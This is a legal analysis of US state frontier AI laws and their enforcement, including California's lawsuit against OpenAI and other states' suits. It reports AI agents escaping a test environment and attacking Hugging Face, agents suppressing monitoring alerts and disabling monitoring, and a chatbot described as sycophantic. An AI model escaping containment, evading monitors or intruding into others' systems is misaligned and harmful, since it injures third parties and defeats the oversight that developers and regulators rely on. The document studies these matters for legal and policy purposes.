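The bar leaves open whether a plaintiff can use a breach of the RAISE Act in a claim under another law. New York copied California's provision that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (New York State Senate, *Duties and obligations*, 2026). In California, that sentence helps plaintiffs because the Unfair Competition Law lets them base claims on violations of other statutes. New York's nearest equivalent, section 349 of the General Business Law, lets consumers sue over deceptive practices but has no general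 ban on unlawful ones. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), New York's highest court refused to let furniture buyers base a section 349 claim solely on the breach of a maintenance-contract statute that gave them no right to sue.

A New York plaintiff therefore needs a deception that would be unlawful even without the RAISE Act. A business customer that bought access to a model because the developer falsely advertised its safety testing might have a claim, but a reader who only noticed that a company had posted no framework would not.

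New York's attorney general can still seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law. This partly replaces the injunction power that S8828 removed.

### The office in the Department of Financial Services

DFS mainly supervises banks and insurers, and the new office will report to its superintendent. The office, like California's OES, will receive developers' incident reports and large developers' periodic summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

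According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer probably can't extend the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion, and it has little excuse for waiting because it can amend its report later. But an enforcer who alleges a late report has to prove what the company's staff knew and when, which usually requires internal messages.

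Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. This lets outsiders expose an incident that a developer concealed, even though they can't see whether the developer reported it. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public, which are the most likely to reveal concealment.

The office also decides how much to tell the attorney general. It "shall consider" passing on incident reports and risk summaries as appropriate, which is a stronger instruction than California gives OES but doesn't require the office to share them. Politics could affect that decision, because the governor nominates the superintendent while New Yorkers elect the attorney general, and the two may be rivals or disagree about how hard to press an industry that the state wants to attract. If the office doesn't share a report, the attorney general can investigate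 the incident only after learning of it another way, such as from the press.

Large developers pay the cost of administering the RAISE Act in "pro rata shares", though section 1428 doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or based on revenue. This protects the office that reads the reports from the budget problem that SB 53 left to California's legislature. But the funding doesn't clearly extend to the attorney general's lawsuits, so the attorney general could have to pay for experts out of the general budget even if the office is well funded.

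The office's power to make rules may be more valuable than its power to fine. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office can consider requiring developers to provide more information after an incident and to send it their frameworks. It might, for example, ask for the results behind each risk summary. The section covers reporting and publication, so a rule that forced developers to hire auditors would have a weak legal basis.

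### What New York left out

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own and requires no independent audit. Morrison Foerster notes the missing whistleblower protections without giving a reason, and the statute contains no explanation for either omission. New York may have left out audits to match California's SB 53, which doesn't require them. Matching California can't explain the lack of whistleblower protections, because SB 53 has those.

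A better explanation may be that lawmakers thought existing law made a separate whistleblower provision in the RAISE Act unnecessary. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it lets them sue over retaliation. An outside tester in New York might be better protected than one in California, whose legislature removed contractors from SB 53. But Section 740 doesn't require AI developers to set up a channel for anonymous reports, and it is of doubtful use to an engineer who works in San Francisco.

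### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the maximum penalties match New York's: $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before Pritzker signed it, lists the four violations that New York and California penalize and a fifth, a large developer's failure to obtain its annual audit.

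McDermott also reports that the penalties go into a special state fund linked to the attorney general. Illinois lawmakers can appropriate money from that fund for the attorney general's work, so the office has a modest stake in winning. This is a weak form of the payment by results that Becker and Stigler proposed, and it carries some of the same risk of encouraging cases for revenue. The incentive is small because there are only a handful of defendants and the penalty for a first violation is capped at $1 million.

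According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, an amendment added the bar on private suits late in the bill's passage. Employees are again the exception to the bar. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains that SB 315 requires confidential reporting channels and amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which already lets employees sue employers that retaliate, to cover good-faith disclosures of violations.

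Illinois informs its attorney general better than New York or California does. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must send each incident report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, so no intermediary decides whether the attorney general should see it. The agency runs the reporting system in consultation with the attorney general, and large developers file disclosure statements and pay fees, as in New York. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* says the fees cover enforcing the act as well as administering it, which would mean developers help fund lawsuits against them, while Rewind 93.5 mentions only administration.

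### The Illinois audits

Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with its framework. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the agency and the attorney general. It must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden.

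The audit report is the most useful evidence any of the three laws produces for an attorney general. With the developer's cooperation, the auditor will already have done the technical work of comparing the company's test records with its protocol. If the public version looks evasive, the state knows a fuller report exists and can subpoena it. An auditor might also find an incident the company never reported, because the framework has to cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

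An annual audit holds a developer only to the developer's own framework, which gives every company a reason to promise less. Audits also come late, so if a company skips a test in February 2028, an audit might not report the omission until 2029, long after the company has released the model.

The auditor's independence is the larger worry because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this arrangement in a two-year field experiment with environmental auditors of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors chosen and paid by the plants routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully,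 and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

Illinois forbids auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but it still lets those companies pay them, the arrangement that biased the Gujarat auditors. Bias is harder to detect in an AI audit than in a pollution audit, because compliance with a safety framework often calls for judgement, while a pollution reading can be taken again. But an AI auditor with only a few prominent clients may fear a public scandal more than an obscure pollution consultant does. Illinois could adopt the Gujarat remedy at little cost by collecting audit fees along with its other fees and assigning the auditors itself.

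Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers amended the terms on auditors' qualifications, audit contents and the protection of proprietary information to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency agency. A federal rule could displace the state audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the agency must recognize federal requirements, including audit rules, that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than Illinois's.

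### California's verifiers and auditors

California took a softer approach in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law.

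Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 states this expressly, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It allows a verifier to accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. Each designated verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding. The report need not name the companies the verifier assessed or include its findings, so it will rarely help anyone decide whom to sue.

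SB 813's effect on private lawsuits changed greatly as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers for three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and made it harder for injured people to win their cases.

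The final act contains no such presumption. In a suit alleging that an AI system caused harm, an audit performed to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the jury that it had an audit, and the plaintiff can reply that the audit was narrow or that the company ignored its findings. Judges could probably have admitted such evidence anyway. The act also rules out liability based solely on failure to meet one of its standards. These rules don't apply to a penalty case under SB 53 over a missing document, because such a case doesn't allege that a model harmed anyone.

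AB 1405 imposes stricter duties on auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during an audit, or assign to the audit anyone who worked on the subject matter for the client in the previous 12 months. If the client's internal safety protocols fall within the audit's scope, the report must state whether the client followed them. It must also disclose any gaps in the auditors' access. Auditors must keep their supporting records for ten years. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules satisfy many of these duties automatically.

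However, the report goes to the client, and the act doesn't require the auditor to tell the state about a developer's breach. Its provision for referrals to the attorney general concerns misconduct by auditors. The act also has no provision on private claims. Someone who lost money because of an unregistered auditor might be able to borrow the registration rule in a UCL suit, but the claim would be against the auditor.

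The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is at least two and a half times what California's Department of Justice said it would need each year to enforce SB 53. Registration fees can cover the registry's costs, while enforcing SB 53 depends on the legislature's budget.

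### Can an office or an auditor replace technical staff?

The states have placed technical knowledge in different hands and given the attorney general different access to it.

| Who examines the developer | What they see | Who pays | What reaches the attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DFS office | Incident reports and summaries of in-house risk | Large developers, through assessments | Whatever the office passes on |
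| Illinois's emergency agency | Incident reports and summaries of in-house risk | Large developers, through fees | Incident reports, sent directly by developers |
| Illinois's auditors | Evidence of whether the developer followed its framework | The audited developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California's registered auditors | Whatever the contract covers | The client | Nothing automatically |

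New York's office is better suited to noticing patterns across companies. If four developers report the same kind of failure and a fifth reports none, its staff can ask why, which a single company's auditor can't do. The office can also issue rules requiring more information when summaries lack detail. But it sees mostly what developers choose to write, and the reporting section doesn't entitle it to the test records behind a summary. Its specialists can help the attorney general prepare a case only if the two offices cooperate.

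The Illinois auditor sees more of one company than New York's office does and produces something close to a finding of breach, which is more useful in court if the auditor is honest and the framework is specific. The attorney general would still need staff who can tell a serious audit from a superficial one, but this is much less work than repeating the audit, and two or three specialists could do it for all the large developers. A state that combined New York's standing office with Illinois's audits, and had the office choose the auditors, would need few technical staff in the attorney general's office.

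Better evidence doesn't raise the penalty, though. Suppose an Illinois auditor reports that the hypothetical developer skipped its $2 million assessment. The attorney general sues, and the developer concedes early to keep its legal fees low and pays the full $1 million. It has still saved $1 million, less those fees. If it skips the assessment again the following year, a new audit exposes the breach and the cap rises to $3 million, so the saving disappears. The audit may therefore deter mainly by establishing the first violation, provided that the attorney general refuses to settle that case without an admission.

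## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from its tests and broken into other organizations' computers. It was the first state lawsuit over those attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. SB 53 had been in force for ten and a half months, and OpenAI is one of the few companies large enough to owe penalties under it. But Bonta based the suit on two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the law of public nuisance.

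### The accusation of February 2026

Nine months earlier, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 itself. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that the release lacked the safeguards required at that risk level, according to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, a news summary. If the claim is right, OpenAI broke the rule that a developer must follow its own framework.

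OpenAI answered that it read its framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed this one couldn't. According to Fortune (2026), Midas replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the lapse especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a developer to choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

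The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a standard that the defendant wrote. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but no court has decided whether to read a safety framework that way. If OpenAI's reading is merely plausible, the state might spend a year on a case worth at most $1 million and lose over the meaning of one sentence.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it has not announced a case over the release. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and SB 53 doesn't set a longer period, so the deadline for a case over a February 2026 release is probably February 2027. Midas found the alleged breach without a subpoena, but SB 53 gives it no right to sue.

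### The July attack and the investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

SB 53's reporting system didn't bring the attack to light. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and it defines "catastrophic" as far greater harm than a break-in at one company. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception also shows a materially higher catastrophic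 risk.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily on July 21. A month later it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request covered conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, so its request is some evidence that even the company thought the law had an important gap.

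Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been involved since the start and that he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying a Politico report). SB 53 wasn't on that list. On September 30 his office served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court 47 days later.

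### The two claims

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC (which runs the business), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and 100 unnamed parties the state can identify later. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped.

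According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges in its UCL claim that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state's examples include an intrusion into Australian government websites in June.

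OpenAI's statements about its testing fit the UCL's ban on fraudulent practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed protections from the models it was experimenting on. OpenAI can argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to be false. Its more specific promises would be harder to defend. The state says these included secure test environments that models couldn't break out of.

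The intrusions raise a harder legal question because California's computer-crime statute punishes people who knowingly enter a computer system without permission, and OpenAI can say that no person there knew what the agents were doing. The state can avoid that problem by arguing that the testing was unfair, a claim that doesn't require a breach of any other law. But the test for unfairness is unsettled, and courts have never considered this kind of conduct.

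The nuisance claim is more ambitious. In California, a public nuisance is an interference with health, comfort or the free use of property that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are foul air and blocked roads. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of testing models that way.

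OpenAI can reasonably argue that the risk of a future attack is not a present interference, and that the intrusion at Hugging Face injured one company rather than a community. Courts in other states have refused to apply nuisance law this broadly. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it wouldn't extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay into a fund for removing lead paint from houses, although it narrowed the order to older homes.

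### What the state wants from the court

The state wants a court order that would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Under the nuisance claim, this would be an abatement order, which would require OpenAI to end the danger it created. The state also wants restitution, civil penalties and disgorgement of OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. Private plaintiffs suing under the UCL can recover only their own money, but a recent state law makes disgorgement available to the attorney general.

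*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking damages. The complaint's title doesn't mention damages, and neither of the laws it cites lets the attorney general recover them for the public. Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover its losses.

A court order probably matters more to OpenAI than the penalties. If a judge sets rules for how the company isolates its models, a breach would be contempt of court, and the state could return to the same judge without starting a new lawsuit. But the judge would have to understand the technology well enough to write the rules. If the order only required "adequate" safeguards, the two sides would have to argue at a later hearing about what that means, and a detailed order could be out of date within months.

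### Why the state didn't rely on SB 53's penalty

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officers abate nuisances, but not SB 53. Accounts of the remedies mention the UCL's $2,500 penalty but not SB 53's $1 million penalty. In another of Bonta's cases, over computer code for 3D-printed guns, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the specific gun statutes in its caption alongside the UCL. The absence of SB 53 from the OpenAI caption is therefore strong evidence that the state isn't seeking that law's penalty.

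The state could still borrow SB 53 by citing a breach of it in the body of the complaint as one of OpenAI's "unlawful" practices, because a borrowed statute doesn't need to appear in the caption. The complaint's introduction mentions no such breach, and neither do press accounts of the two claims, so SB 53 is at most a supporting argument. If the state did borrow it, OpenAI could object that the legislature had already set the penalty for a breach. A ruling on that objection would also affect the separate suit in which nonprofits are trying to borrow SB 53.

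The older laws give the state several advantages.

| | SB 53 | UCL | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | None |
| Court orders to change conduct | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, to end the nuisance |
| Recovery of money or profits | No | Yes | Payment toward ending the nuisance |
| Defence for an honest, reasonable misstatement | Yes | No | Doesn't apply |

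But these advantages can't fully explain the choice, because Bonta could have sued under all three laws. UCL penalties add to those under other laws unless the legislature provides otherwise.

Doubts about whether SB 53 covers the conduct explain more. The law lists four violations, and careless testing is not itself one of them. The state had already said that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, so it would have contradicted itself by claiming that OpenAI failed to report the attack.

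A claim that OpenAI broke its own promises looks stronger. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to SB 53's wording. But SB 53 makes only the published framework enforceable, and that framework concerns catastrophic risk. The state would have to show that a particular promise in it covered experimental models at the testing stage. It may not yet have the records to do so, since it accuses OpenAI of withholding them.

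The attorney general may also want to avoid losing the first SB 53 case. A ruling that the law doesn't apply to models in testing wouldn't bind other trial courts, but developers would cite it, and an appeal could make it binding statewide. California allows plaintiffs to amend their complaints, so the state can add an SB 53 claim later if OpenAI's documents show a clear breach. The evidence so far best supports the explanation that SB 53 didn't clearly cover what happened, while the older laws covered it well enough to bring a case.

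### How the number of violations sets the penalty

The state has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The table shows the total for the two named defendants under four possible counts. The last two use hypothetical numbers.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
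| Each loss of control that OpenAI has admitted | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each day that a misleading statement stayed online | 365 | $912,500 | $1.825 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, 400 times the UCL's $2,500. If each of the 80 losses of control had also violated SB 53, the penalties under that law could have reached $80 million, compared with $200,000 against one defendant under the UCL. The UCL would allow larger penalties only if the court counted violations by the size of the audience for OpenAI's statements. That gives the state a financial reason to stress deception, even though the attack is more alarming.

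California courts have counted violations in different ways. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the trial judge calculated penalties by the day, and an appeals court upheld the total of about $6.8 million against the online retailer for misleading price comparisons. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted marketing materials and other communications. The trial judge set the penalty at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations of the UCL and a related false-advertising law, or $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million because the state hadn't proved what the company's sales staff said to doctors in conversation.

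That reduction shows what the state would have to prove against OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), but most of them have probably never read a page about how the company isolates its test models. The state would need web traffic records, advertisements or sales documents to show how many Californians the statements reached. Business customers who received security assurances before signing contracts would be easier to count, but there are far fewer of them.

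The judge must impose a penalty for each proven violation but can set it anywhere up to $2,500. The judge must consider, among other things, how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's net worth. A high count usually brings a lower amount per violation, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines sets an outer limit, so a total in the billions is very unlikely. At the low end, the $400,000 in the table's first row equals about four minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

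Proposition 64, the 2004 ballot measure that restricted private UCL suits, also requires the attorney general and local prosecutors to spend UCL penalties on consumer-protection work. The attorney general's office therefore has some financial interest in a high count of violations. A large award could fund SB 53 enforcement for years, although the money isn't reserved for AI cases.

### Eight lawyers and a disputed subpoena

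The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervisors and five deputies. The department had requested eight staff in total for SB 53, not all of them lawyers, and its estimate for that unit works out to about $250,000 per person a year. At that rate, if the eight lawyers each spent half their time on the OpenAI case, it would cost about $1 million a year, not counting expert witnesses for trial.

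Bonta has been expanding his office's AI work, according to The American Bazaar. His office also has to defend California's AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law for now, but the case still takes up time that state lawyers could spend enforcing such laws.

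So far, the state has needed little technical expertise because OpenAI has published much of the evidence. In October, the company reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta relies on both in the complaint, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state will face a harder task when OpenAI's engineers testify that the company's safeguards were reasonable by the standards of the time, because it will need experts to contradict them.

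The state's greatest advantage over a private plaintiff was its ability to ask questions before it sued. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure no outsider could have demanded. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", but they are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK notes, and some may have harmed nobody.

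The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because a company can give many briefings without handing over internal records. The state sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena, which isn't long for a large company to produce records of dozens of incidents.

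California's attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena without suing over the underlying conduct. By filing a full case, Bonta gained the right to question OpenAI's staff under oath and to demand documents under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow points out that this depends on the case not settling first. A settlement could require better safeguards while leaving the public with little more information than it had before.

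Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53's whistleblower protections may help here, even though the state isn't seeking the law's penalty, because the employees they protect do the kind of testing at issue.

The lawsuit and the February accusation together suggest that a state is more likely to sue after visible harm. The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the wording of a policy, and no lawsuit followed. The Hugging Face attack had a known victim and worldwide news coverage, and it led to a suit within four months. Two episodes can't establish a pattern, and the stronger evidence in the second would have led any enforcer to act. But SB 53's documents are meant to expose problems before an attack, and the state has yet to sue over a breach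 found at that stage.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had power over OpenAI that attorneys general don't have over most technology companies, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general oversee charities. When OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business in 2025, it had to satisfy both California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. According to *Too Much Chatter?*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the board in a September letter that the plan was "subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission.

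Bonta cleared the restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments. One of them was an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, Shopifreaks reports. These promises may be easier to enforce than an SB 53 framework, because OpenAI can't change them by publishing a new version on its website. If the committee didn't review the experimental models, or reviewed them only superficially, California might have a claim for breach. Private plaintiffs and most other states would have no such claim.

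The caption cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, so the state doesn't appear to be suing for breach of the agreement. It can still use the agreement as evidence of what OpenAI promised or as leverage in settlement talks. OpenAI can also cite the agreement to show that Bonta approved its structure and safety arrangements about a year before he accused it of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Bonta can reply that he approved the company's promises and is suing over how it behaved.

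This leverage comes from OpenAI's unusual history, so the case is weak evidence of how easily a state could pressure a rival with no charitable parent. California would have to rely on its ordinary powers against such a company.

### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that California "appears to single out OpenAI" when every major AI lab has identified the same problem. In the same statement, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the company had worked extensively and openly to understand its models' misbehaviour and would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for disclosing incidents.

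The complaint that California singled out OpenAI has some basis. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and California has sued neither. But OpenAI may be only the first defendant, since Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta said on September 30 his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. There are also ordinary reasons to start with OpenAI. The company says it hasn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta's office, which put eight lawyers on this case, can't easily sue three companies at once.

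A company that broke the law usually can't escape a penalty by showing that others did the same, unless the state singled it out for a forbidden reason such as retaliation for protected speech. The objection to being singled out is stronger as a policy argument. If only OpenAI has to follow a judge's testing rules, its rivals can keep using cheaper methods until the state sues them or they change voluntarily. A rule for every developer would avoid that problem, and OpenAI has supported such rules in Congress.

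The suit weakens the worry that a defendant's home state will be reluctant to sue a company that helps its finances. Bonta sued even though, according to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Florida and eight other states have also sued OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT's users.

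Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had yet ruled on any part of the case. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first response wasn't due until mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI will probably begin by asking the judge to dismiss the nuisance claim.

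## Suits by other states and the politics of choosing whom to sue

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before California did. Eight more states sued on October 14, and Texas and Oregon followed over the next five weeks. None of these eleven states has a frontier AI disclosure law. Their attorneys general sued under general consumer-protection statutes, mostly over ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers and other vulnerable users. The cases are still good evidence of how attorneys general choose a defendant when the choice is entirely theirs, as it is under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act.

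### Florida's suit and its attempt to stop new models

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in rural Highlands County on June 1. In his *Complaint* (2026), he alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and he blames the chatbot for suicides, mass shootings and children's dependence on it. His prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI denies that its products had any connection to the shooting.

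Florida's suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The state wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade-practices law, twice the limit in New Mexico. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations and set a penalty of $375 million. The same number of wilful violations in Florida would allow a penalty of $750 million. New Mexico later also won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance.

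One count in Florida's suit against OpenAI relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental notice and consent before a company collects data from children under 13. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that state attorneys general can enforce that act only there. Florida replied that it had disclaimed every federal claim and cited the act only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the federal judge returned the case in September, holding that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a federal violation. The dispute over which court would hear the case took about ten weeks. The state court still has to decide whether Florida can use the federal act this way, a technique that resembles borrowing under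 California's UCL.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and from misrepresenting its safety, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He wrote that AI executives had been calling on governments to restrain their industry and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models three days earlier. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

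The first of those requests reaches far beyond Florida. OpenAI can keep Florida's children off ChatGPT, but it can't change how it develops models for Florida alone, so a judge in Highlands County would be regulating engineers in San Francisco. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) describes the consequence of disobeying more narrowly, as a ban on releasing future models in the state, which a judge could more easily justify.

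### Eight states, then Texas and Oregon

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All of their attorneys general are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. They allege that the company made the chatbot agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and helped some of them plan violence.

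Mayes alleges under Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act that OpenAI concealed how "uniquely sycophantic" the chatbot is (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). Nebraska also cites a law on the design of online services for children, and West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities (The Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). Some states want OpenAI to delete data it collected unlawfully from minors (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

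The states also seek penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Their most ambitious request is for an order that would forbid OpenAI to build self-improving models without ensuring their alignment with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026, relaying Reuters). Researchers have no agreed test for such alignment, and a judge hearing a consumer-fraud case would be poorly placed to devise one.

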